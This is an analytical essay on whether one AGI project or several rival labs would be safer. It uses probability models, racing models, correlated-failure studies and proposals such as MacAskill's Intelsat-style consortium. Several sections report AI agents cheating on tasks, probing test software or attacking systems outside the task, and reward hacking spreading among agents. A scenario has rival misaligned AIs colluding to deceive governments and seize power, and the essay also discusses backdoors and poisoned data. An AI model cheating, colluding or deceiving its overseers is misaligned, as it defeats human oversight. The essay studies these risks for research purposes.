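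The same reasoning suggests that if three projects had equal resources and one was misaligned, the other two would keep about two thirds of the influence. In that case, q would be low if catastrophe means losing everything, but high if it includes permanently losing a third of the future. The argument also gives little reason to expect a low q if the misaligned project starts with most of the resources, as it might if it had been the leader.

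In the comments on Christiano's post, Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written widely on AI alignment, raises several objections. People may be unable to copy a strategy that is too complex or subtle for them to understand. An AI that defers to its users will go along with some of their mistakes, and an unaligned competitor without this handicap can exploit those mistakes. Dai therefore sees a tension between keeping an AI under human control and making it competitive. He also notes that keeping a fair share of influence might not secure most of what people want if time is short.

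Christiano replies that following people's preferences need not mean carrying out their bad business plans. An aligned AI could act on a broader request, such as to acquire resources and keep its user in control of them. It could use everything an unaligned AI would know about which resources are valuable. That might answer the objection about complex strategies, if humans can build such an AI, but they would still need to judge whether it was really keeping them in control.

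Christiano also argues that even if researchers know how to align AI, some people may not bother, or may hand their resources to an unaligned system because it seems like a good idea at the time. An unaligned AI might also care more about the distant future than people do, which Christiano accepts could give it a one-time advantage. With several projects, a lab that knows how to align its AI could therefore still lose ground because customers or governments preferred another system.

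Christiano says he wrote down the strategy-stealing assumption for use in other arguments, which is different from showing that it is true. Dai suggests treating it as a goal, since people could work to remove the reasons it might fail. If that is too hard, he thinks the alternatives include gaining a large enough advantage to prevent any unaligned AI from arising, or getting the world's governments to prevent it together. Doubts about the assumption are therefore a reason for centralisation. Someone who trusts neither a single project nor the ability of several to defend themselves would have to rely on governments to limit what anyone may build.

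### Why theft and subversion give opposite answers

Weight theft supports the urn argument, because dangerous technology can spread after a single leak. In an example from the debate over Forethought's essay, a thief has a 50 per cent chance of success against a single project. With three projects, the thief has to divide the effort and has a 33 per cent chance against each. The chance of stealing at least one model is then 1 − 0.67³, or about 70 per cent. To bring that back to 50 per cent, each project would have to reduce the thief's chance of success against it to about 21 per cent.

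Some projects would also be less careful about security than others, and a thief could target the least careful. A government project that was only as careful as the average company might therefore be more secure than several companies. More people would also know how to build the most capable models, and any of them might leak that knowledge or be a spy.

Forethought agrees that a single project's weights would probably be harder to steal, but expects thieves to try harder and perhaps earlier. If this raised their chance of success against the single project from 50 to 70 per cent, its advantage in the example would disappear. A government could also provide or require strong security at several companies. The important question would then be whether each company was secure enough, even if a merged project would be more secure.

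Forethought thinks centralisation is more likely to stop weaker groups from stealing models than to stop China, which has the skill to get past strong defences and would have more reason to try. A single project could therefore do much to keep dangerous models from criminals and smaller states while doing little to preserve the American lead over China. The value of keeping models from these weaker groups depends partly on the balance between attack and defence. If a stolen model lets a small group build weapons that nobody can defend against, one leak could be disastrous even if every project is well run.

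Unlike a thief, an attacker who wants to control all of the most capable AI must subvert every project. With the same invented 33 per cent chance against each of three projects, the chance of subverting all of them is 0.33³, or about 4 per cent. Merging them into the single project of the example would lower the chance of a leak from 70 to 50 per cent, but raise the chance that one attacker controls all of the most capable AI from 4 to 50 per cent. Which change matters more depends on what a thief could do with a stolen model and what an attacker could do with a monopoly.

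An attacker may not need to subvert every project. If two of the three would be enough to overpower the last, the attacker's chance of success is about 26 per cent. If one is enough, the chance is 70 per cent, and subversion, like theft, depends on the weakest project. The claim that an attacker must reach every serious project therefore assumes that each could resist or expose the others. A lab with only a small share of the computing power might count as serious because its models score well, but be unable to do either.

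Competition might make each attack easier. Forethought acknowledges that when competition is fierce, chief executives may more easily justify moving fast without proper checks, which would help anyone trying to plant a secret loyalty. Even if this raised the chance of subverting each project from 33 to 50 per cent, the chance of subverting all three would be only 12.5 per cent, but the chance of subverting at least one would be 87.5 per cent.

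### How racing raises the risk at each project

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives a simple mathematical model of how competition erodes safety. Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. The teams differ in capability, and each can go faster by taking fewer safety precautions. The model's solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team would gain by changing only its own.

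In a simplified version with two teams, the leader is ahead in capability by Δ and chooses a level of safety s, between 0 and 1, which is also the chance that its AI is safe. A team can make up for lower capability by cutting its safety by the same amount, so the runner-up can win if its own safety is slightly below s − Δ. A team gets 1 if it wins with a safe AI, 1 − e if its rival wins with a safe AI, and nothing if there is a disaster, where e is the enmity between the teams. When e is 0, a team does not mind who wins, and when e is 1, losing to a rival with a safe AI is as bad as a disaster.

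The runner-up can expect nearly s − Δ if it overtakes the leader and (1 − e)s if it lets the leader win, so overtaking is better for it when s is greater than Δ/e. Any more caution than that would let the runner-up win, so the leader chooses s = Δ/e, or full safety if Δ/e is more than 1.

With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader can maintain a safety level of 0.6, which means a 40 per cent chance of disaster. If the enmity rises to 1, safety falls to 0.3 and the chance of disaster rises to 70 per cent. Halving the lead also halves the safety level. The runner-up makes the race more dangerous even though it never builds anything, because the leader has to cut safety to stay ahead.

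More teams raise the chance of disaster because the gap in capability between the best two tends to be smaller. If the teams' capabilities are drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1, the average gap for n teams is 1/(n + 1). With an enmity of 1, the chance of disaster averages 67 per cent for two teams and 83 per cent for five. *Racing to the Precipice* finds that the increase is especially large if taking risks matters more than skill in developing the AI.

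Armstrong and colleagues found, to their surprise, that information about rivals' progress can also increase the danger, because a leader who knows that a rival is close behind has a reason to cut back on safety. This complicates the case for making labs more open so that outsiders can notice failures. It may help to distinguish between publishing a model's faults, which other labs need to know about, and publishing exactly how far each lab has got. In practice this is hard, because a description of what a model did wrong often reveals what it can do.

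The racing model and the urn argument both favour fewer projects. In the urn argument, every project's system could cause a catastrophe, whether or not the project is first. In the racing model, only the winner's AI could, and extra teams raise the risk by making the winner less careful. The model leaves out the possibility that a runner-up rescues everyone after the winner fails, so it can't be used to estimate q. It also assumes that a team with full safety never has a disaster, so a lone team would be perfectly safe in the model. A real team could take every precaution it knew of and still miss a fault in its system.

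The model's other assumptions are also strong. *AI race*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that the model applies to any technology where the first team gets a disproportionate share of the benefits and can speed up by relaxing precautions. If several AI companies can make large profits whoever is first, they lose less by coming second and have less reason to skimp on precautions. Companies might also find that careful testing improves their product.

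Merging the Western companies would leave China in the race, and Forethought warns that it might make China speed up. In the simplified model, suppose a Western project leads China by 0.4 and their enmity is 0.8. The project can then maintain a safety level of 0.5. If China responds to a merger by closing half the gap, the safety level falls to 0.25. A race between governments could also be more dangerous because it might lead to war.

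Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum dispute the idea that countries have to race. They present the view they oppose as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting but both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate. In their example, each country gets a payoff of 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, each country does better by racing, whatever the other does.

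They think this view underrates how much racing endangers the country that wins. If the added risk reduced the lone racer's payoff from 4 to below 3, each country would do better to hold back if it expected the other to do so too. They accept that racing may be warranted against an opponent that is certain to race, but argue that a country can influence whether its opponent does. A working agreement would lower p without changing the number of projects, but each side would have to believe that the other was keeping to it.

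### Repeated gambles and the unilateralist's curse

The urn argument resembles the unilateralist's curse, but the two problems need different remedies. The urn argument concerns repeated gambles, which are dangerous even when everyone agrees about the odds. The curse arises when several actors can each do something that affects everyone, and they disagree about whether it is a good idea. The most optimistic one goes ahead, even if nearly all the others correctly judge that it should not.

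Suppose each new AI system has an independent 5 per cent chance of being misaligned. If one project trains four systems, the chance that at least one is misaligned is about 19 per cent. If three projects each train four, it rises to about 46 per cent, even if every lab estimates the risk correctly. A single project that trained twelve systems would face the same 46 per cent, so merging the labs helps only if it reduces the number of systems trained or makes each one safer.

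Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum stress that the dangers could arise at different times, including long after somebody has built AGI. An aligned model could train a misaligned successor, or people could misuse a later version. This weakens the idea that a project is safe once it has built one aligned AI. Both a monopoly and a group of rivals would have to keep preventing such failures, but a monopoly has fewer aligned systems to fall back on when prevention fails.

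To illustrate the unilateralist's curse, suppose five labs have each developed a model that is too dangerous to release, and each has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly concluding that its model is safe. If the labs decide separately and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one releases its model is about 41 per cent. Centralising development in a single project with the same error rate would reduce that chance to 10 per cent, because one group would make the decision instead of five.

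A shared decision could further reduce the chance of a wrong release. If no lab could release a model unless at least three of the five agreed that it was safe, the chance would fall to about 0.9 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for the single project. The labs could make this decision together while keeping their own staff and weights. Forethought suggests a similar arrangement for training, in which labs would need a central body's approval before they trained significantly more capable AI.

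A vote of this kind gives less protection against repeated gambles. If all five labs correctly estimate that a model has a 5 per cent chance of being misaligned and consider that acceptable, they will approve it, and they may approve the next one for the same reason. They would need a limit on the total risk, or a rule that stops further training until alignment methods improve. The vote also works only if the labs judge independently and can examine one another's evidence, and if a lab that loses the vote stops.

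## Whether separate projects would fail for the same reasons

Most of the figures for three projects, like those for the vote among five labs, are based on the assumption that failures are independent, which may well be wrong. For example, a flood can knock out a hospital's mains supply and its diesel generator together if both are in the basement. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, because one cause makes several supposedly separate parts fail at once.

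### What a common cause does to the numbers

Take three projects again, each with an illustrative 20 per cent chance of failing. If they fail independently, all three fail 0.8 per cent of the time. Now suppose that half of each project's risk comes from something they share, such as a training method that stops working on very capable models. This shared cause strikes with probability 0.1 and makes all three fail. To keep each project's total risk at 20 per cent, its chance of failing when the shared cause doesn't strike has to be 1/9, since 0.1 + 0.9 × 1/9 = 0.2. The chance that all three fail is then

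0.1 + 0.9 × (1/9)³ ≈ 0.101,

or about 10 per cent. A fourth or a tenth project would barely lower it, because the shared cause would strike those too. Each project is exactly as reliable as before, so someone who inspected the labs one at a time would not notice the difference.

Correlation between failures also lowers the probability of a mixed outcome, in which some projects fail and others don't, from 48 to about 27 per cent. The effect on total risk depends on q, the chance that a mixed outcome ends in catastrophe.

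| q | Three independent projects | Three projects with a common cause |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6% | 13% |
| 0.3 | 15% | 18% |
| 0.6 | 30% | 26% |
| 1 | 49% | 37% |

If one good project can nearly always put things right, the common cause more than doubles the risk. If one bad system is enough to cause a catastrophe, the common cause lowers the risk, because the same number of failures is concentrated in fewer cases. The two effects cancel when q is about 0.44.

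Three projects are still safer than one if q is below about 0.37, compared with 0.4 when failures are independent. The case for rivals therefore still holds with a common cause of this size, but the benefit is much smaller. When q is 0.1, two extra projects reduce the risk from 20 per cent to 13 per cent, compared with 6 per cent if failures were independent.

### Knight and Leveson's 27 programs

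Software engineers faced this problem decades ago. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority answer. If the versions fail independently, a majority will almost never be wrong at the same time. The computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

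Knight and Leveson gave students at two American universities the same specification for the part of an anti-missile system that decides from radar echoes whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked alone and were told not to discuss the project. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random cases and compared the results with those of another program that they had good reason to trust.

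Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9 per cent of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times as many as expected if they had failed independently at their individual rates. On two tests, eight programs failed at once.

About half of the faults involved more than one program. For example, four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which works in exact arithmetic but can go wrong when a computer rounds the numbers. Copying between classmates doesn't seem to explain the shared failures, since the common faults in the preliminary analysis all involved programs from both universities. Even the most experienced real-time programmer made several of the same mistakes as others.

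Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are simply harder, so people working independently make mistakes in the same places. Ordinary testing may also remove the unusual faults and leave the common ones. Both explanations could apply to alignment, and if labs use similar tests, the faults that survive testing would tend to be alike.

The experiment involved one small program and mostly inexperienced programmers, and Knight and Leveson did not conclude that N-version programming never works. A vote among all 27 programs would have been right on every test, because no more than eight ever failed together, so separate versions can be very useful without being independent. Some supporters of the method attacked the experiment anyway, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of inaccuracy.

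Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot establish that failures are independent in systems that must almost never fail. This problem is worse for AI projects, because nobody can run enough of them to measure how often catastrophes occur.

Interest in N-version programming has revived now that AI has cut the cost of writing programs, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). But if one model writes every version, the versions may share more faults than the students' programs did.

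### How backups can backfire

A backup can also introduce dangers of its own. The political scientist Scott Sagan studied this in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), after the attacks of 11 September 2001 had led American officials to post more guards at nuclear sites. He described three ways in which extra protection could make a site less secure:

- Common-mode error, in which the extra part disables the others or fails with them. A new guard might be working for the terrorists, for instance.
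- Social shirking, in which each guard takes less care because there are others to catch whatever they miss.
- Overcompensation, in which people feel safer and so take bigger risks.

In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan simulated adding guards to a simple security system. The results supported two of Sagan's three mechanisms, including common-mode error.

Sagan's best-known nuclear example concerns the American radar base at Thule in Greenland, which watched for Soviet missiles. As Geoff Forden retells it in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (Arms Control Wonk, 2009), the US Air Force kept a B-52 bomber flying over the base. If the radar went silent, headquarters could ask the crew whether an attack had destroyed the base or communications had merely failed. The bomber crashed about seven miles from Thule. If it had hit the base, it would have silenced both the radar and the bomber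 that backed it up, and American commanders might have thought a nuclear war had begun.

A government could make a similar mistake with AI if it gave one lab's model deep access to a rival's systems to watch for trouble. If that model were misaligned, the safety check itself would have given it access to the rival's systems. Shirking might mean that nobody inspects a widely used dataset because each lab assumes another has done so. Overcompensation could lead a regulator to approve riskier training because it expects a rival lab to deal with any failure, even if that lab couldn't.

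### What AI projects share

The leading labs share many possible causes of failure:

- **Training methods.** They all use much the same training process. If it produces models that only appear aligned once they are capable enough, it could do so at every lab.
- **Public data.** They collect much of their text and code from the same internet. Other developers could also have collected the text that Pliny the Liberator planted for DeepSeek.
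- **Chips.** Nvidia and Google design different AI chips, but the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures both. A flaw in one design would affect only its users, while tampering at the factory might affect nearly everyone.
- **Cloud and security suppliers.** OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed contracts for computing power with Amazon and with Microsoft. Labs may also use the same software for logins or monitoring. Third-party software was Cathedral's way into Anthropic, and a weakness in a popular product could expose every lab that bought it.
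- **Staff.** Researchers move between labs and take their methods and assumptions with them. Several of Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI. A spy could also work at two labs in turn.
- **Government.** Officials can make the same demand of every lab in their country on the same day.

Poisoned data might affect the strongest labs most. Banerjee and Aarne cite a study of 24 models in which larger ones learned harmful behaviour from small amounts of poisoned data faster than smaller ones. But labs filter their data differently, so the same text might get through at one lab but not another.

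No single rival is the best fallback against all of these failures. American and Chinese labs use similar methods and much of the same public data, so a Chinese lab would be a poor fallback if a training method failed everywhere. But the US government could give the same order to five American labs and could not compel a Chinese lab, which would have to answer to its own government.

### Models descended from other models

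Two models may also derive from the same earlier model. Many companies start from an open-weight model and train it further, so their own model keeps most of the original's weights. Others distil another company's model.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports that a Google model and one from the company Writer both got about 22 per cent of one set of multiple-choice questions wrong. On 99.87 per cent of those, they chose the same wrong answer. The researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between the two models. Whatever the explanation, someone who relied on them as independent checks because they came from different companies would have been badly mistaken.

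Distillation does not necessarily pass on every fault. The new model learns only from the old one's answers, so it might pick up a habit that affects many of them, such as flattering users or cutting corners. A backdoor triggered by a secret phrase would be less likely to spread this way, because the phrase would probably never appear in the questions. Copying the weights is riskier, because the backdoor would be copied too and would remain unless later training removed it.

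### How similar the models' mistakes are

Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models to see whether such similarity is common. The models answered the same set of questions, each with three wrong answers. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with a third if they had picked wrong answers at random. Coming from the same company raised agreement by only about two percentage points. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies and used different designs. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' mistakes grow more alike as models become more capable.

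In a test of nine models from seven developers, Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked each model how pairs of sentences were logically related, and took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when independent models would have been wrong together on fewer than one. To work out how many independent judges the panel was worth, Kohli used the formula

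k/(1 + (k − 1)φ),

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. A correlation of 0 means that one judge's error gives no information about another's, and a correlation of 1 means that they always err together. With nine judges and a φ of 0.391, the panel was worth 2.18 independent judges. However many similar models anyone added, it could never be worth more than 1/φ, or about 2.6. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) reaches a related mathematical result, that the error rate of a growing group of equally correlated models may level off above zero. People also make some of the same mistakes, but by Kohli's measure human judges were worth between four and six.

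Correlations between pairs of models can understate how often a larger group fails together. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 models failed on the same 5.2 per cent of the problems, while the pairwise correlations predicted 2.3 per cent. Chen attributes the difference to a shared cause that affects all the models at once, which pairwise correlations cannot capture. However, the 5.2 per cent represents only 17 problems, and errors in the answer key could account for some of them.

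Different models' errors are even more strongly correlated in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models make the same mistake, which works equally well for two projects. If their chances of failing are p₁ and p₂, and the correlation between their failures is ρ, both fail with probability

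p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

If two projects each fail 20 per cent of the time, the probability that both fail is 0.04 + 0.16ρ, where ρ is the correlation between their failures. That is 4 per cent if ρ is 0, about 10 per cent if it is 0.39, as on Kohli's panel, and about 16 per cent if it is 0.77. The common cause in the three-project example corresponds to a ρ of 0.44. In one comparison, Gorbett and colleagues found that choosing models from different families, rather than the same one, lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. But the rate of shared mistakes fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent, partly because it also depends on how accurate each model is.

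These correlations come from test questions, and nobody knows how strongly the catastrophic failures of whole projects would be correlated. Two models can make the same mistakes in mathematics and still have different goals. The studies are better evidence on whether one lab's model can check another's. When all nine of Kohli's judges agreed, they were right 91 per cent of the time, while nine independent judges of the same quality would have been right about 99.99 per cent of the time. If the five labs in the release vote each relied on their own model's judgement, they might have the equivalent of only about two independent votes.

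Investigators can catch some shared mistakes by asking two models about both a claim and its opposite. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one of them, even if nobody knows which. But if both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, they will pass this check and appear to agree on the truth. A government that compares a suspect model with two others should therefore take disagreement seriously, but be cautious about treating agreement as evidence that the models are right.

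### Where the models differ

Models differ far more in how often they cheat. The security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure how often AI agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. It covers 20 models and averages each one's results over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs. At the other extreme, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports rates of 50.9 per cent for Grok 4.7 and 62.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic had the seven lowest rates, according to 东方财富网's *AI 作弊率测试出炉* (2026).

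This range limits how often certain pairs can fail together, since the rate at which two models both cheat can't exceed the lower of their individual rates. If GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash attempted the same tasks, they could both cheat in at most 0.8 per cent of cases, whatever the correlation. One lab that has largely solved a problem is therefore a valuable check, even if all its rivals have failed at it, provided its model's low score doesn't come from recognising the test.

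Cheating rates differ within companies as well as between them. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0 per cent of runs and its Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6 per cent, so one developer's models cover most of the range. How a developer trains each model seems to matter a great deal, so a single project with several alignment teams might produce some of the same variety.

AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* gives evidence of both similarities and differences between models. When given hacking tasks with strict limits on what they could do, every model sometimes tried to break the rules. 茄子 (2026), in *最新安全评估报告*, lists rates from 7.8 to 14.1 per cent for the five models, all from OpenAI or Anthropic. But the models cheated in different ways, for example by searching the internet for solutions, attacking a system outside the task or probing the test software for the answer. More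 capable models did not cheat more often, so AISI thinks the details of training had a large influence.

If rival projects share a fault that shows up differently in each, one lab may find a symptom that leads the others to look for the cause. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* argues that an AI could more easily deceive a sole organisation, because one organisation would usually put less effort into attacking its own systems than a field of competitors would.

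### Whether rival AIs could collude

Rival projects could also fail together because their AIs cooperate against people. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, describes such a bargain between AIs in one of its two endings. An American company and a Chinese company have each built a misaligned superintelligence, and the two governments believe that these systems are helping them make peace. Under the treaty, both countries adopt a jointly designed AI, Consensus-1, which will supposedly keep the peace and serve humanity.

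In reality, the two systems have designed Consensus-1 to enforce a deal of their own. The American system has more power and gets most of the world's resources, while the Chinese system is guaranteed a small share. The Chinese system has some leverage because it could warn people about the American one and set off a war that might destroy the American one. It is capable, knows about the danger and still has time to act, so it could have served as a fallback, but it does better by keeping quiet.

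A misaligned rival already counts as a failure in the formulas for several projects, so this story doesn't add to the risk they give. It does undermine the hope that misaligned systems with conflicting goals would at least restrain one another.

The weaker system's decision would depend on what else it could get. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a joint takeover has a 50 per cent chance of success, that the stronger system has promised the weaker one 10 per cent of everything, and that there is a 50 per cent chance it would keep that promise after succeeding. The weaker system can expect 0.5 × 0.5 × 10, or 2.5 per cent. If it only wants as large a share as possible, and people would reliably give it more than 2.5 per cent for exposing the plot, it should expose the plot. In the scenario's other ending, the American system is aligned, and the United States offers the misaligned Chinese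 system some resources in space in return for its cooperation.

Rival AIs might not manage to collude, for several reasons. The stronger system might break its promises once it had won, unless both could build something like Consensus-1 and trust it. Each system would also have to find out that the other was misaligned without the developers noticing. If half of all rival systems were aligned, a misaligned system that approached one at random would have an even chance of being reported. Systems that shared only a wish to escape human control would also have plenty to fight over once they had escaped it.

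Some of these obstacles could shrink as AI improves. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* discusses programs that can read each other's code to check how the other will respond, which lets them cooperate where uncertainty would normally prevent it. The post presents this as a way to help people keep agreements, but two misaligned systems could use it to enforce a bargain against people. Similar training might also help them predict each other.

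Experiments show that bad behaviour can spread between AI agents without any bargain between them. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, ran 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents. When the instructions said that work would count if it passed the visible tests, 33 per cent of agents cheated before seeing any teammate's work. Among agents that saw a successful cheat, 94 per cent cheated. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34 per cent of agents still cheated.

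The habit also carried over to new tasks. Of the agents that had earlier seen a successful cheat, 70 per cent cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32 per cent of those that had seen an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest.

These agents copied a shortcut that helped them with their own work, which is very different from plotting against people. But if agents from different labs exchange code and messages, they could pick up the same fault from one another even after their developers have trained and tested them separately.

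## The case for a single project and the safeguards it could contain

If rival labs tend to fail for the same reasons, having several of them gives less protection than it would if their failures were independent, and competition still makes each of them hurry. Supporters of a single project would accept fewer attempts in return for more care over each one. They would also build into the project some of the checks that rivals now provide.

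### What supporters are asking for

The best-known call for a national project comes from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises American lawmakers. Its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) recommends funding a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI first. The government would sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and give their supplies the highest defence priority. Several firms could hold these contracts and keep their own staff and weights, so the programme would not centralise development as its name suggests. It would pool public money, but speed up the domestic race instead of ending it.

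When Axios (2025) asked Michael Kuiken, one of the commissioners, about the danger of people losing control of AGI, he acknowledged risks along the way but said he would rather the American government had the technology than the Chinese government. That is a reason to care which country builds AGI first, but it does not help that country control it.

In *America's Superintelligence Project*, Harris and Harris (2025) come closer to proposing a single project. They run Gladstone AI, a company that studies AI and national security, and they interviewed more than 100 specialists over a year. They leave open whether the government should nationalise the labs, hire them or support them at arm's length. They think that if one department oversaw a project, it would probably have to be the Department of Energy. They would leave the daily work to companies, because most of the specialists they asked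 doubted that officials could run it well.

Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, a note by the philosopher William MacAskill, describes a true monopoly. A coalition of democracies would build AGI together and forbid its members to train comparable models outside the project. MacAskill thinks most of the gain would come from having a monopoly on developing AGI, at least for a short time, and from limits that stop the leading country from becoming a dictatorship.

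### The benefits at full strength

With no domestic competitor, a project could set strict rules and keep to them. Hastings-Woodhouse pointed out in 2025 that Anthropic's safety policy at the time let the company lower its safeguards if a less cautious developer was overtaking it. Each lab can defend such a clause, since a careful lab that falls far behind loses its influence. But if every lab has one, the least careful developer sets the standard for all of them. A single project could fix one set of thresholds for pausing and would have no reason to make an exception for competition, at least from other Western developers.

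The time a single project gained would be most useful late in development. MacAskill thinks that even a pause of a few months during an intelligence explosion could be hugely valuable, because by then AI could do much of the safety research. If AI let the project do, say, twenty times as much of this research each month, a three-month pause would yield as much as five years of earlier work. MacAskill accepts that these AIs might not be perfectly aligned, but he thinks people could still control them, or pay them for the work, as long as they were only about as capable as humans. A monopoly could also develop the less dangerous uses of AI first and ban others.

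Security is Harris and Harris's main concern. They believe that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated all the leading American labs, and that the United States has no real lead until it fixes this. One researcher told them that colleagues joked about working at "the leading Chinese AI lab". In November 2024 the two visited a large data centre with former special forces soldiers, who found a way to disable a $2 billion facility for less than $30,000. The facility's head of security thought repairs would take at least six months. Cheap additions could block some versions of the attack, but other weaknesses lie deep in the supply chain. One Taiwanese company makes about 70 per cent of the small controllers that monitor servers even when they are switched off. A government could replace such parts more easily in one purpose-built complex than in every company's buildings.

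Pooling would also help to fund work that investors neglect. Harris and Harris argue that private money already improves AI's capabilities well, so the government should pay directly for security, oversight and methods of controlling very capable AI. The government could not easily pay for everything else, since the largest cloud companies expected to spend $300 billion on infrastructure in 2025, nearly a fifth of the federal discretionary budget.

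Harris and Harris also address the fear of concentrated power. If one company automates its research and leaves the others behind, a few executives could control superintelligence without any public mandate. A former OpenAI researcher told them that the company's board only pretended to oversee it, though some current employees disagreed. On this view, a monopoly may emerge even if nobody designs one, and a public project could at least begin with a legal chain of command and leaders who answered to elected officials.

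### Testing the benefits

Forethought doubts that these benefits would last once other countries and attackers reacted. The effect on China matters most, because the project could slow down safely only if it had a comfortable lead.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that American labs are 24 months from AGI and Chinese labs are 30 months from it. If a merger makes American research 20 per cent faster, the American project reaches AGI in 20 months and its lead grows from six months to ten. But if Chinese research also becomes 20 per cent faster in response, China gets there in 25 months and the American lead falls to five months, because an equal speed-up shortens the gap in the same proportion as both timelines. The merger preserves the original six-month lead only if China speeds up by no more than about 15 per cent.

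Harris and Harris agree that China would respond. Everyone they asked thought the energy use of a superintelligence cluster would be impossible to hide, so they expect China to know from the start, accelerate its own work and try to disrupt the American project. But they doubt China could try much harder than it already does, given the trillion yuan it had just committed to AI infrastructure. Forethought thinks China could still increase its effort, and might even blockade Taiwan to cut off the supply of chips. It acknowledges that it could be wrong about the race, for example if China lacks the computing power to compete.

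A merger might also affect diplomacy. None of the national security professionals whom Harris and Harris interviewed took cooperation with China on AI seriously in 2025. However, according to Liu and Widder's *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged* (2026), Presidents Trump and Xi were due to continue their talks on AI at a summit in Shenzhen by November 2026. Announcing the project as a way to beat China would make those talks harder, while announcing it as a way to slow down might help them if China could check that this was true.

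A single project would also attract stronger attacks, and Harris and Harris's plan might make it easier to disable. Intelligence specialists told them that the links between widely separated data centres would be too vulnerable, which favours building the main cluster in one region. A cheap attack like the one they describe could then stop the West's most advanced training for six months, long enough to use up the entire lead in the example. If the companies had stayed separate, an attacker would have had to hit each of them.

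The value of extra time also depends on how dangerous misalignment is. Forethought puts the chance of a misalignment catastrophe below 10 per cent, which is lower than many researchers' estimates. It also thinks regulation could feasibly curb the worst effects of racing between Western labs. Someone who thinks misalignment is much more likely, or who expects no useful regulation, could accept all of Forethought's objections about China and security and still consider a few months' pause worth the concentration of power.

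### A project modelled on Intelsat

MacAskill proposes an international organisation intended to keep the benefits of a monopoly without giving one country control. He bases it on Intelsat, a satellite consortium that governments set up in 1964. The founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are essential to making advanced chips. Other countries, including China, could join later. Members would need the organisation's permission to train any model using more than 10²⁷ calculations, and the organisation would hire one or more companies to build AGI.

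Votes would be allocated by ownership share. The United States would hold 52 per cent and the other eight founders a combined 15 per cent. The draft treaty reserves another 10 per cent for all countries in good standing, meaning those that have not attacked members or trained very large models without permission. Later members could buy the remaining 23 per cent.

Ordinary decisions need a simple majority of the votes, which the United States holds, so it could pass or block them alone. Major decisions need two thirds of the votes. They include choosing the company that builds AGI, deploying a model, releasing its weights and setting limits on the AI's values, such as a ban on loyalty to any one country or person. The nine founders together hold 67 per cent of the votes, just enough to pass a major decision if they all agree.

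The two-thirds rule might not stop the United States from taking every major decision by itself. Companies may buy shares but get no votes. If companies bought the whole 23 per cent and the count covered only voting shares, the United States would have 52 votes out of 77, or 67.5 per cent. In MacAskill's summary of the design, major decisions also require the consent of two thirds of the founders (six of the nine), which would prevent this. His draft treaty omits that requirement. The omission matters more because amending the treaty is itself a major decision, so any group with enough votes to take one can also change the rules for later votes.

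Half of the computing power would be in the United States and half in other founding countries. Leaders from every founding country would have access to switches that could shut down the data centres. If any one of them could stop everything, the switches would protect against a reckless majority but also let nine governments halt the project by mistake or as a threat. If each had an invented 2 per cent chance per year of stopping it wrongly, at least one would do so in about 17 per cent of years. MacAskill suspects that the United States would refuse this arrangement. He mentions an alternative in which each founder owns some of the chips and can destroy only those.

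Remote switches also conflict with good security. Hastings-Woodhouse wants the data centres isolated from outside networks, and notes that this rules out switching them off remotely. Foreign founders would therefore need their own people at each site, with the right and the physical means to cut the power.

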